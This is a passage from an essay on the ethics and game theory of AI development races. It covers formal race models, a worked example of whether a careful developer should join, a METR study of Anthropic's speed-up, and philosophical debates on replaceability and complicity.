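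Suppose that there are *n* teams, all with safety level *s*, and that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning goes up by ε/μ. Winning is worth *s* × *e* more to it than losing, so it gains ε × *se*/μ. But it would have won anyway one time in *n*, and in that case it has added ε to the chance of a disaster, which costs it ε/*n*. The teams stop cutting corners when the gain equals the cost, which happens at

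*s* = μ / (*en*),

or at complete safety if that figure is above 1. More teams mean less safety because a team pays for its own carelessness only if it wins, and with more teams it is less likely to win.

If every team knows the others' capabilities, the leader only has to worry about the team in second place. Suppose the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses a safety level of *s*. To overtake it, the second team would have to lower its own safety level to *s* − Δ. Winning that way has an expected value of *s* − Δ for the second team, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*), where *e* is the enmity between the teams. Overtaking is worthwhile only if *s* is above Δ/*e*, so Δ/*e* is the highest safety level the leader can choose without giving the second team a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.3 and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.3 and has a 70% chance of causing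 a disaster.

The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derived give these chances of disaster when *e* is 1 and μ is 2:

| Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 3 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| 5 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Ignorance helps because a team that doesn't know where it stands has to choose one safety level for every situation, including those where it is so far ahead or behind that cutting corners would gain it nothing. A team that knows its position can take risks only when a rival is close enough that they could help it win.

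Knowing more about rivals can sometimes lower the risk. If two teams have little enmity (0.2) and nearly equal skills (a μ of 0.5), the risk is 72% when each knows only its own skill and 35% when both know everything. Extra teams can also lower the risk when each knows only its own skill and skill matters a great deal. Only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against more rivals. With an enmity of 0.5 and a μ of 5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%.

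Today's AI companies are closest to the table's last column, since public rankings compare their systems soon after release. The model's main limitation for judging premise 4 is that all its teams have the same motives, so it cannot represent a newcomer who is more careful than the rest. But it does show how a careful newcomer might become careless. Enmity in the model is much the same as the belief that the technology would be terrible in a rival's hands, which brings a careful developer into the race. A developer with that belief has a reason to accept more risk to prevent a rival's victory. With three fully informed teams, halving everyone's enmity lowers the risk from 53% to 32%.

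The model also leaves out customers who avoid unreliable products and regulators who punish recklessness. Both make caution less of a disadvantage than Armstrong and colleagues assumed.

Cutting corners on safety can be tempting even when it hurts the person who does it. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) describes a repeated game in which unsafe play earns more in the current round, whatever the other player does. Two unsafe players earn 2 points each per round and two safe players earn 1 each, but unsafe play builds up a risk of losing everything at the end. If that risk can exceed about 13%, the two players do better together by playing safely. Below that, they earn more on average by ignoring safety, so people who disagree about the size of the risk may also disagree about whether the race is a problem.

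### When both sides would rather hold back

Armstrong and colleagues assumed that everyone keeps racing and asked how carefully. Others have asked whether rational governments would race at all.

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) accepts, for the sake of argument, two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race to build superintelligence, and tries to show that racing would then be a mistake. The first is that the first country with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, enough to defeat even a nuclear power. The second is that governments are rational and care most about their own survival.

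If superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, that power would have good reason to attack the project before it was finished. Secrecy wouldn't solve the problem, because rivals who could still spy on the project could keep up with it, and the others would have more reason to attack. A decisive advantage would also require AI to improve very suddenly, which would leave the least time to learn to control it. Even if the Americans kept control, whoever ran the system would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as over foreign armies.

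Katzke and Futerman conclude that the race is a *trust dilemma*, in which each side prefers that both hold back but races if it expects the other to race. They illustrate it with these payoffs to one country:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 10 | 0 |
| You race | 2 | 1 |

(Their table has two of the pairs the other way round, but only this order fits their description.) In the table that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum used, racing never did worse than holding back, but here it does much worse if the rival holds back too. If *q* is the chance that the rival races, holding back is worth 10(1 − *q*) and racing is worth 2 − *q*, so holding back is better when *q* is below about 89%. This is why Katzke and Futerman think that inspectors wouldn't have to catch every violation for an agreement to work. But the result depends heavily on the 10. If joint restraint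 is worth only 3, holding back is better only when *q* is below 50%.

They also show how a government could rationally build something that might kill everyone. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20% chance that China will build one if it doesn't. Suppose it also considers Chinese domination as bad as extinction. It will then build one, because it prefers a 10% risk to a 20% risk.

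But few people think being dominated is as bad as everyone dying. Suppose losing control is three times as bad as Chinese domination, and China would also have a 10% chance of losing control if it built the system. Building then has an expected harm of 0.10 × 3, or 0.30. Holding back has an expected harm of 0.20 × (0.10 × 3 + 0.90), or 0.24, so it is the better choice. Arthur Compton, who had feared German atomic bombs in 1943, reasoned in the same way about the chance that an atomic test would set fire to the atmosphere. He said it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

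### Four possible races

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, tried to work out when a ban on superintelligence would be in a country's own interest. Most of them are at KU Leuven, a Belgian university, and two belong to the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such a ban. In their model, each of two countries either pauses or races, and a country that wins by racing has a 15% chance of losing control. Four other things affect the choice:

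- how far ahead one country is
- how much better it is to win than to lose
- how uncertain success is
- how bad it would be to lose control, compared with how good it would be to win safely

Different combinations lead to four kinds of outcome. In "Safe Harmony", both countries pause. In "Preemption", both race, even if they know that racing will probably end badly. "Trust" is the trust dilemma again, where both would prefer to pause but each fears that the other won't. In "Subversion", the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and is likely to win anyway, while the country behind races because that is its only chance to catch up.

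The formulas in their appendix show how bad losing control has to be before pausing makes sense. The thresholds below are for two equally capable countries. A value of 1 means losing control is as bad as winning safely is good.

| | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes everything | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes everything, and success is more uncertain | 0.8 | 2.2 |
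| Loser gets 30% of the winner's benefit | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Both countries race below the figure in the first column, pause above the figure in the second, and face a trust dilemma in between. These thresholds are surprisingly low. If losing control means extinction, it would presumably be more than twice as bad as winning is good. Someone who accepts the model and still wants to race must think that leaders don't expect a loss of control to be that bad, or that the model leaves out something important.

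An important limitation of this model is that a country that pauses can still win, and if it does, its superintelligence is certain to be safe. The "pause" is therefore closer to a perfectly careful race than to a ban. If present methods can't make superintelligence safe however long developers take, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, a pause would have to last until someone found a method that could. The model also ties the speed a country gains by racing to the safety it gives up, whereas a real country that pauses falls behind because it has stopped working.

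Roussel and colleagues mention other limitations. The countries in their model make one permanent choice, whereas real ones can keep revising their decisions. They expect that adding more countries would make pausing harder. They also treat each government as a single decision-maker, though a president facing an election may care more about the next two years.

Their evidence that fear of losing control is growing is weaker than their mathematics. Much of it dates from 2023 and 2024, including President Biden's executive order requiring developers to share safety test results. Trump revoked it in January 2025.

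An opinion piece in The New Indian Express uses the model to criticise Amodei's proposal that American companies slow down while the government tightens limits on China's chips. It calls the proposal "a Subversion document" because Amodei assumes the country that is behind won't stop, and he wants to make sure it can't catch up. According to the piece, the way out of Subversion is to make the other country more afraid of a catastrophe rather than cut off its chips.

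The formulas partly support this. If the leader has an 88% chance of winning when both countries behave alike, it will pause, whatever the other does, once losing control is about 1.4 times as bad as winning is good. The trailing country won't pause until losing control is 3.6 times as bad, or 4.1 times if the leader's chance is 98%. A bigger lead therefore makes the trailing country slightly less willing to stop, but it also cuts that country's chance of overtaking a paused leader from 38% to 8%. Amodei could reasonably prefer a rival that is unlikely to win, even if it refuses to stop, to one that might stop but has a real chance of winning.

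### War as a cost of racing

In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) make a similar case without a formal model. They warn that a country that races could lose to its rival, start a war or lose control of AI. None of the formal models above counts war as a separate outcome.

Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to expect a race to make war more likely. Governments can't count AI capability the way they count missiles, so two countries might each believe they would win. A country falling behind might hand nuclear decisions to machines to save time. Much of the world's supply of advanced chips comes from Taiwan, which China claims, and a race would make a crisis there more dangerous. But governments may not start a war over superintelligence while many officials still regard it as science fiction. China and the United States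 also both have nuclear weapons, which makes either hard to attack. Rendall and colleagues conclude that the effect on international relations is very hard to predict.

They also suggest that a country can help a rival be safer by sharing safety technology, without racing against it. During the Cold War, the United States told the Soviet Union about devices that stop people from using nuclear weapons without permission, because an unauthorised Soviet launch would have been a disaster for America too. No country benefits when its rival loses control of an AI system, so a government that finds a better alignment method has good reason to share it with its rivals.

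These papers agree partly because some of the same people wrote them. Dung is an author of *Against racing to AGI*, the KU Leuven paper and *Triple Risk*, and all three conclude that racing is less rational than it looks. The papers are also about countries, which can sign treaties. AI companies in a trust dilemma have fewer ways to establish trust, and antitrust law would often limit what they could agree to.

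### A worked example

None of these models includes a developer who is more careful than its rival and has to decide whether to take part, but a simple calculation can. All the inputs are invented, and "disaster" again means losing control, or keeping control and then misusing the technology.

Suppose the careful developer abstains and a single rival builds superintelligence without competition. The rival has a 0.30 chance of losing control and, if it keeps control, a 0.30 chance of misusing the system. The chance of disaster is then 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.30, or 0.51.

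If the careful developer joins, each developer has a 0.5 chance of winning. Competition makes the rival hurry, which raises its chance of losing control to 0.40. The careful developer has a 0.25 chance of losing control and a 0.05 chance of misusing the system. If the careful developer wins, the probability of disaster is 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.05, or about 0.29. If the rival wins, it is 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.30, or 0.58. The average is about 0.43, so joining is better than abstaining.

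Now suppose the race is fiercer, and the chance of losing control rises to 0.45 for the careful developer and 0.50 for the rival. The average becomes 0.56, which is worse than if the careful developer had stayed out.

| | If the careful developer wins | If the rival wins | Overall chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstain | – | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Join a mild race | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Join a fierce race | 0.48 | 0.65 | 0.56 |
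| Abstain, with a 15% chance that the rival stops too | – | 0.51 | 0.43 |

In the fierce race, the careful developer is still safer than its rival, and slightly safer than the rival would have been on its own (0.48 against 0.51). Joining does harm because it makes the rival more dangerous, and the rival wins half the time. A developer can therefore be the best holder of the technology and still be wrong to take part.

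The careful developer would need at least a 24% chance of winning to justify joining the mild race, and at least 81% for the fierce one. If it expects a 50% chance of winning, joining the mild race stops being worthwhile once competition raises each side's chance of losing control by about nine more percentage points. Nobody can measure the effect of competition anywhere near that precisely.

The last row of the table assumes that abstaining has some chance of stopping the rival as well, for example by helping to bring about a law or an agreement. If that chance is only 15%, abstaining is as good as joining the mild race. The careful developer could also follow Rendall and colleagues' suggestion and do safety research while abstaining. If that research lowered the rival's chance of losing control from 0.30 to 0.19, the result would again be about 0.43. That is a large improvement to expect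 from one organisation, and some of the research may be possible only for people with the most capable models. But a developer that claims it can make its own system much safer ought to explain why it can't do the same for someone else's.

### What the sums leave out

Abstaining also has drawbacks that the table doesn't show. If superintelligence goes well, it might cure diseases, and an extra competitor might bring those cures sooner. Suppose disaster is 100 units worse than a good outcome. Joining the fierce race raises the chance of disaster by about five percentage points, an expected loss of about five units. Earlier benefits arrive only if there is no disaster, which has a 44% chance, so they would need to be worth about 12 units to make up for the extra danger. Someone who thinks of disaster as a bad decade might accept that trade, but someone who thinks of it as extinction probably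 wouldn't, because the benefits would still come later if people survived.

Adding the risks together also weights every disaster equally. In the mild race, joining reduces the chance of misuse from 0.21 to about 0.11 but raises the chance of losing control from 0.30 to 0.325. If losing control kills everyone while misuse leads to a dictatorship that eventually falls, joining could be a mistake even though it lowers the total.

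The table also leaves out time. If a race brings superintelligence forward by three years, everyone has three fewer years to solve alignment, write laws and prepare in other ways. The higher chance of losing control already accounts for some of that loss, but people would also lose three years of ordinary life before the danger arrived. The table also includes only one rival. With several, a newcomer is less likely to win, though it may also affect an already crowded race less.

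### Whether careful developers make others careful

A developer with little chance of winning could still be right to take part if its competitors copied its good habits. People at Anthropic call this a *race to the top*. A fairly small influence on others can matter more than winning. In the mild race, adding a careful developer with only a 10% chance of winning would raise the chance of disaster from 0.51 to 0.55 if competition raised the rival's chance of losing control from 0.30 to 0.40. If the developer's example instead lowered the rival's chance of losing control to 0.25, the chance of disaster would fall to 0.46.

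The best evidence for such influence is the spread of safety frameworks, in which a company says what precautions it will take as its models become more dangerous. Anthropic published the first in September 2023. OpenAI followed in December and Google DeepMind in May 2024. That month, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen companies promised governments to publish frameworks, and by March 2025 METR had counted twelve that had done so.

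The other companies may not have been copying Anthropic, or not only Anthropic. METR, then called ARC Evals, had helped develop the idea, and the British government asked the leading companies to publish their safety policies before its summit in November 2023. Frameworks would probably have spread without Anthropic, though perhaps later or in a vaguer form. Taking part still has a real advantage, because an outside group can design a framework but only a company with competitive products can show that it is possible to follow one and stay in business.

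A framework is only useful if the company follows it even when doing so hurts its business, and companies can rewrite their own frameworks, as Anthropic has. A company can also easily copy a document without adopting the caution it describes. In the example, the race to the top has to lower the rival's actual chance of losing control, and nobody has shown that the frameworks have done that.

Comparative ratings are another kind of evidence. The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index of July 2025 gave Anthropic the best grade, a C+, followed by OpenAI with a C and Google DeepMind with a C−. Meta and Elon Musk's xAI got Ds. By December, OpenAI had risen to a C+ and Google DeepMind to a C. This is consistent with a race to the top, but two reports five months apart are a very short record. The ratings support Anthropic's claim to be more careful than most of the companies it might displace.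 They don't show that Anthropic's own chance of losing control of its AI is low enough to justify joining those companies, since in July none of the companies rated scored above a D for its plans to keep superintelligence under control.

Amodei's call for a slowdown in September 2026 might have become a better example, but The New Indian Express points out that none of the rival chief executives who endorsed it specified a speed. It says the only part of Amodei's plan anyone has carried out is letting outside evaluators work inside a laboratory, and it objects that the company invites these evaluators, whereas a bank examiner works for the banking supervisor.

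David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, has also complained that METR shares investors and staff with Anthropic. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR relies on donations and takes no payment for evaluations, though companies give it free use of their models. METR's largest study of Anthropic was still unflattering.

### METR's findings at Anthropic

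METR's staff spent eleven weeks, from August to October 2026, examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewing its employees. From this, METR estimated that Anthropic had doubled its pace. The estimate covers well-specified tasks and compares the company's current pace with its pace from March 2024 to October 2025. METR also tried to work out how much of the speed-up came from using AI to do the research.

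The main measure was an index combining the results of many tests. Since October 2025, scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes METR as confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR thought AI was responsible for most of the speed-up, perhaps 80%, but was very unsure of that number.

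The doubling is a rough estimate, and METR said that the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), different ways of analysing the data gave answers from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. The index covers tasks whose answers are easy to check, so it may overstate progress in general, and the earlier period may have been unusually slow. Anthropic's employees thought that the newest internal model made them about twelve times as productive, but METR treated these informal polls as very weak evidence. Even if programmers did write code twelve times as fast, research might speed up by much less, because they may still spend most of the week waiting for experiments to finish.

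Much of the speed-up would have been invisible from outside. Three of the models behind it were unreleased, and Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone looking only at public models could still argue that the rate of progress had hardly changed. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.)

The finding weakens a common version of Anthropic's defence, in which the company has to stay near the frontier but does not advance it. In March 2023, Anthropic said it did not wish to advance the rate of AI progress. METR estimates that the company made as much progress in the year to October 2026 as in the two years before. During METR's visit, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down, which would include Anthropic. This isn't hypocritical, since someone can want everyone to slow down without being willing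 to do it alone.

However, METR compared Anthropic with the company's own past and didn't try to estimate what would have happened without it. If OpenAI had been speeding up just as much for the same reasons, Anthropic's absence might have changed the date of superintelligence very little. The study shows that a careful developer can move very fast, which premise 4 has to allow for, but it doesn't show how much that developer sped up everyone else.

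Outsiders can't check the conclusion properly either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. According to ETV Bharat, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster. If he is right, the redactions limit the harm Anthropic does by being in the race. But they also make it harder for anyone to judge how large that harm is. In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the dangerous information is how capable a rival is, and Anthropic let METR publish an outline of Anthropic's own capabilities. The case for publishing it anyway is that governments and voters, who aren't in the model, need to know too.

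### Whether safety-minded founders started the race

Some critics who share Anthropic's fears think that its founders did a great deal to speed up AI before they started the company. Amodei led research at OpenAI, and he and several future colleagues worked on GPT-3, the 2020 language model that persuaded many people to invest in larger ones. The same year, McCandlish, Amodei and others published a paper on "scaling laws", showing that language models improve predictably as they get larger and are trained with more data and computing power. Every competitor could use the paper to decide what to buy, so McCandlish had already helped to write one roadmap before the one he withheld in 2026.

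The critics add that Anthropic then had to keep up with the leaders to satisfy its investors and pay for its computing, so it became a third strong competitor. In their view, people worried about safety supplied the ideas, staff and respectability the race needed.

Anthropic's defenders respond that computer chips were getting better and cheaper anyway, so if nobody had built large language models in 2020, someone would have built them later on much better chips. Progress would then have come in a sudden jump, with less time to study weaker systems first. The defenders would rather have dangerous AI arrive earlier and more gradually.

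This holds only if chips would have improved at the same pace either way, and they probably wouldn't have. The success of language models led companies to spend enormous sums on AI chips and data centres. Without that success, developers starting later would have had less powerful hardware than today's, though more powerful than 2020's. The early start may still have made progress smoother, but it also led to the spending on hardware that is now making progress faster.

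One episode suggests that Anthropic's restraint made little difference once the race was under way. The company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 but decided not to release it then. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November, and the rush to build chatbots began. Anthropic launched Claude the following March. Its decision to wait delayed Claude by most of a year and may have delayed the rush by a few months, but didn't prevent the rush.

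The critics' history is mostly about the decision to enter the race, and founders who were wrong to enter could still be right to stay. Suppose other companies are already competing so hard that the rival in the worked example has a 0.40 chance of losing control whether or not the careful developer is there. The chance of disaster is then 0.58 if the careful developer leaves and still 0.43 if it stays. The case for staying is stronger than the case for joining was, because the damage from extra competition has already happened. But every company in the race can make this argument, including those that did the most to start the race, and it becomes more persuasive as the race gets worse.

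## Whether refusing to take part is morally neutral

The defence of building concludes that refusing has victims, which is correct as a prediction if all five premises are true. People usually take this to mean that whoever refuses is also to blame for those victims, much as if he had harmed them himself. That stronger claim needs its own argument, because none of the premises is about blame. Philosophers have debated it since the 1970s, and their best-known example is an unemployed chemist.

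### George and the weapons laboratory

In *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973), J. J. C. Smart and Bernard Williams debate whether the rightness of an action depends only on its consequences. Williams, who thought it didn't, describes a chemist called George who has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. George's health is poor, his wife has to support the family, and the strain is hurting their small children. An older chemist can get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons. The older chemist isn't keen on them either, but he points out that if George refuses, the work will continue and the job will go to someone without his scruples, who will probably push the research harder.

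A utilitarian has to say George should take the job, since his family would be better off and the weapons research would go more slowly. Williams objected both to this answer and to how easily utilitarians reach it. In his companion example, soldiers are about to shoot twenty captives, and their captain offers to free nineteen if a visitor called Jim shoots the other one. Williams thought Jim probably should shoot the captive, but he didn't think this was obvious.

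Williams argued against *negative responsibility*, the doctrine that people are as responsible for what they fail to prevent as for what they do. Under this doctrine, it doesn't matter that the rival, not George, would do the extra research. Williams thought it did matter, because people build their lives around their deepest commitments. If George has to drop his whenever someone else's plans mean that doing so would lead to a better outcome, his actions no longer come from anything he believes in. Williams called this a loss of *integrity*.

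A utilitarian could try to allow for this by counting George's misery at work against taking the job. Williams replied that if taking the job is right, a utilitarian should regard the misery as irrational, and it would be odd to base the decision on an irrational feeling.

Integrity explains why George might refuse the job without first proving that refusing has the best results. It doesn't show that other people should refuse, since someone whose deepest commitment is to keep superintelligence away from dictators could cite integrity as a reason to join an AI company. It also doesn't settle how much harm George may allow for the sake of his principles. J. J. C. Smart, Williams's opponent in the book, thought that people who put rules ahead of consequences had to answer a charge of "heartlessness". If the rival's extra zeal would lead to a million deaths, George's integrity looks like a poor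 reason to let the rival have the job.

The example also fits AI companies less well than it first appears to. George would do good by being slower and worse at the job than his rival. A company that wants to be the careful holder of superintelligence has to be good at the job, because it has to win the race or at least keep up.

### The bandits and the beans

Jonathan Glover's *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975) also begins with the argument "If I don't do it, someone else will." Glover's example is a scientist who uses it to defend his work on chemical and biological weapons, while admitting that it would be better if his country did no such research. Glover accepts that the scientist may well be right that someone else would replace him, and asks whether that justifies what he does.

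He then imagines a village where a hundred people are sitting down to lunch, each with a hundred beans. A hundred armed bandits arrive and each steals one villager's lunch. The next week the bandits feel guilty, so each takes a single bean from every plate instead. No villager would notice the loss of one bean, and each bandit can say he has made no difference to anybody. But together the bandits still take all 10,000 beans, and the villagers go hungry.

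Glover answers that when harm comes in degrees, someone who causes a hundredth of it is responsible for that hundredth, even if nobody could detect so small a share. In his example, each bandit has taken a hundred beans, which is one lunch, just as he did the week before. The same would apply to a thousand researchers who each bring a dangerous technology forward by a few hours.

Glover did not apply this rule to harms with a sharp threshold, such as the result of an election. Shelly Kagan (2011) argues that people who care only about consequences can handle these cases by considering the chance that one person's act will cross the threshold. Suppose a company can lose nineteen researchers without trouble but has to cancel a project when it loses the twentieth. A researcher who doesn't know how many others have left has about a one-in-twenty chance of stopping the project by leaving, which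 may be reason enough to do so.

Neither approach covers Glover's weapons scientist, because someone else does his share of the work if he stays at home. If a bandit stays at home, the villagers keep a hundred beans that he would have taken.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Derek Parfit (1984) argued that an act can be wrong because it is one of a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. He imagined two people who shoot a man at the same moment, when either shot alone would have killed him. Neither makes the man worse off, because he would have died anyway, but together they kill him. To avoid blaming bystanders, Parfit counted as jointly causing a harm only the smallest group that could have prevented it by all acting differently.

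This applies to companies racing at the same time. If three American companies would each build a superintelligence even if the other two didn't, no single company's choice changes the outcome, but all three are responsible for what they could have prevented by stopping together. If Chinese companies would have built it just as soon, they share that responsibility, and the American companies are still responsible too.

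Parfit's rule is less useful when several people apply for the same job, because the rival who didn't get George's job has done nothing. Still, hardly anyone would excuse a hired killer because his client could have hired someone else.

### What replaceability does and doesn't excuse

William MacAskill, a philosopher who co-founded the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, was more favourable to *replaceability* in a 2014 paper on choosing a career. He argued that the good or harm people do in a job is the difference between what happens if they take it and what happens if the next candidate does. He was defending people who take well-paid jobs, in finance for example, to give much of their income to charity. If such a job does some harm, the next candidate would do most of it anyway, but probably wouldn't donate as much.

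The same reasoning shrinks the good that people do in admirable jobs, since a charity that loses one strong applicant can usually hire another. Replacement is also rarely complete, because the next candidate may be less able and will leave a gap somewhere else. By 2017 MacAskill was more cautious. In an article for 80,000 Hours, he and Benjamin Todd concluded that it was almost always a mistake to take a job whose direct effects were seriously harmful, even if the benefits seemed greater.

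Being replaceable can remove a reason to refuse a job without providing a reason to accept it. Suppose George's rival for a weapons job would bring a new weapon forward by ten months. If George would do the same, refusing wouldn't delay the weapon, but his only reason to accept is the salary. If he would bring it forward by only six months, he has another reason to accept, because the weapon would arrive four months later than if his rival took the job. Someone who defends joining an AI company therefore has to say what they would do differently from their replacement.

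Someone who helps build AI may be right that a replacement would have sped up the race just as much and done less to make it safer, if they have ordinary programming skills and unusually good judgement about safety. This can't be true of someone whose rare talent is for making models more capable, because their replacement would have been slower.

Every participant can use the excuse at the same time. Three companies may each say, truthfully, that the other two would carry on without them, but this is true only because the other two are acting on the same excuse. Smart thought questions like "What if everybody refused?" overlooked the most likely case, in which some people do a thing and others don't. A company has to decide knowing that some of its rivals will probably continue, so the excuse can be sound even though everyone uses it. But a company that builds only because the others do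 should be glad to stop if they all stop. If it turns down a workable agreement to do so, it must have had some other reason for building.

People can also owe each other restraint for reasons of fairness. *Ethical Theory Spring 2019* (2019), course notes from Pomona College, objects that Glover considers only whether an act makes a difference to others, though failing to do one's part can be unfair even when it makes no difference. A biologist who had secretly continued recombinant DNA experiments during the 1974 pause might have hurt nobody, but would have taken advantage of every colleague who waited. This argument has less force for AI at present, because the leading companies have not stopped, so there is no pause to take advantage of.

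### Doing harm, allowing it and taking part in it

Most people think doing harm is worse than allowing it. A surgeon may not kill a healthy patient for organs that would save five others, even though the five will die without them. If George refuses the job, the rival does the extra research and George merely fails to prevent it.

Some refusals are still wrong. Someone who watches a child drown in a shallow pond has done something terrible, but he could have saved the child without endangering anyone else. Building a superintelligence to keep it from someone worse is more like the surgeon's case, because the rescue could kill people who haven't agreed to the risk. Many people who accept the distinction would make an exception if enough lives depended on it, and a defender of building can argue that billions of lives do. Even so, someone who proposes to endanger people for their own good needs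 better evidence than someone who declines to, and the premises about what rivals would do are among the hardest to establish.

Christopher Kutz argues in *Complicity* (2000) that people can be responsible for harm even if they made no difference to it. One of his examples is the bombing of Dresden in February 1945, in which thousands of airmen took part and about 25,000 people died. The city was already burning when the second wave of British bombers arrived, and any one crew could have stayed at home without changing the outcome much. Kutz holds that each airman was still accountable for the destruction because he intentionally did his part in it.

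Kutz's argument handles George's case better than Parfit's rule does, because George's work in the laboratory would be his own even if someone else would otherwise have done it. But nobody can be complicit in something that isn't wrong. If racing to build superintelligence is justified, a researcher who helps does nothing wrong by taking part, so we can't use Kutz's argument to decide whether to race. Being complicit also doesn't always mean that someone should leave. A clerk in a brutal ministry who deliberately loses the files of people it wants to arrest is part of the ministry, but may do more good there than anywhere else.

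After the war, Germans who had kept their posts under the Nazis often said that they had stayed to prevent something worse. In her 1964 essay "Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship", Hannah Arendt answered that people who choose the lesser evil "forget very quickly that they chose evil". She also rejected the plea that someone else would have done the job, because a court tries a person and not a cog in a machine.

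The comparison is limited, because AI companies are not committing mass murder and their employees can resign without fear of the police. But the forgetting she described can also happen without a dictatorship. Someone might join a company because he fears what it is building and hopes to limit the damage. After a few years of good pay, likeable colleagues and small compromises, he may think of the work as just his job. One way to check is to ask whether he still considers the work dangerous and can name something that would make him leave.

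### Three ways to refuse

Whether a refusal has victims also depends on what the person does next. When someone withdraws silently, the employer fills the vacancy. If the replacement is less careful, the result may be slightly worse than if the first person had stayed, so the accusation that refusing has victims is most plausible in this case. Joseph Rotblat also left Los Alamos silently, but only because the authorities forbade him to explain why.

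A public refusal is an attempt to change what other people do, and it can still influence them after the employer hires a replacement. Glover thought that people who act independently make it easier for others to resist pressure. The effect depends on who is listening and whether they believe the speaker, and they are more likely to believe someone who has given something up. But people can sometimes be heard without resigning. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”*, reports that in July more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed a letter calling for tools to slow automated AI development.

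A person can also refuse and work on the problem elsewhere, for example by doing safety research at a university or helping a government write rules. Outsiders rarely get to study the most capable models before release and have no say in what a company does with them, so their work may be less effective than a job inside the company, but it doesn't help the company compete.

### Why Joe Carlsmith joined Anthropic

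Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher who spent almost seven years studying the risks of advanced AI at Open Philanthropy, a charitable funder. In November 2025 he went to Anthropic to help design Claude's character and the written principles for how it should behave. He explained his reasons at length in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, where he also gave an unusually bleak view of his new employer's business.

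He put the chance that this technology destroys humanity's future in double digits. He wrote that Anthropic might play a part in this, and that "everyone who chooses to work there should face this fact directly". He thought no one, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely. He also thought the medical and economic benefits did not justify the risk, and that the only viable justification for trying was that someone else might build it instead.

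His case for joining is that a company at the frontier, unlike outsiders, can study the most advanced models and publish what it learns, show that careful practices are workable, and give warnings that people believe. He thought Anthropic unusually likely to do these things, and felt worse when he imagined the industry without it. He cautioned that this comparison has to include what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing otherwise, and that one should be wary of any story in which the company does the right thing at a crippling cost to its business.

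Carlsmith argued that his job at Anthropic could be worth doing even if the company does more harm than good. He accepted that employees tend to strengthen whatever their employer is doing, so someone at a harmful company should expect to do harm unless their particular work is an exception. He also disagreed with the view that people worried about AI should work only on restraining it. He argued that a pause is useful largely because it gives researchers time to make AI safe, and someone has to do that research.

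Carlsmith raised a good objection to his own role. Most of the danger may come from AI systems that disobey their written principles, in which case better principles won't help much. He gave this some weight, but thought a system could also do great harm while following badly written principles, and that the principles might affect how easily people could misuse AI to seize power.

He had also considered whether Anthropic should follow the policy it would want every company to follow, which would presumably be to stop. He answered that some competitors say they will continue whatever anyone else does, so Anthropic's restraint would not be part of a shared policy. That is a fair answer about those competitors, but it does not address the ones that might stop. Its strength also depends on how soon the determined competitors could finish if the others stopped.

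One reader commented that the essay "reads as a full justification for not working at Anthropic", and suggested that Carlsmith could have worked toward an international treaty instead. Carlsmith had said that much of his uncertainty was whether he could do more good elsewhere, but he chose not to explain his thinking there. So he left out the comparison that matters most for deciding whether a third course, such as working on a treaty, would have been better.

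In the LessWrong comments on *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, a reader asked Carlsmith why someone whose work might show that a model was unsafe should own shares that would fall in value if he said so. He agreed that the conflict of interest was real. He said he would accept the shares for now, because the sum was too large to turn down casually, but might give them up later. He could donate some of the money, and he also cared about his family and his freedom to choose other work. Arendt would have recognised the danger, but Carlsmith has some protection against it because he published his fears before he started the job, and anyone can compare them with what he says in a few years.

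### Why Jacob Coxon left

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old British mathematician, instead spent three years on pre-training, the stage at which a model learns from vast amounts of text and other data. He moved from OpenAI to Anthropic in May 2026 because he thought it was more open about safety, and announced his resignation on 8 September.

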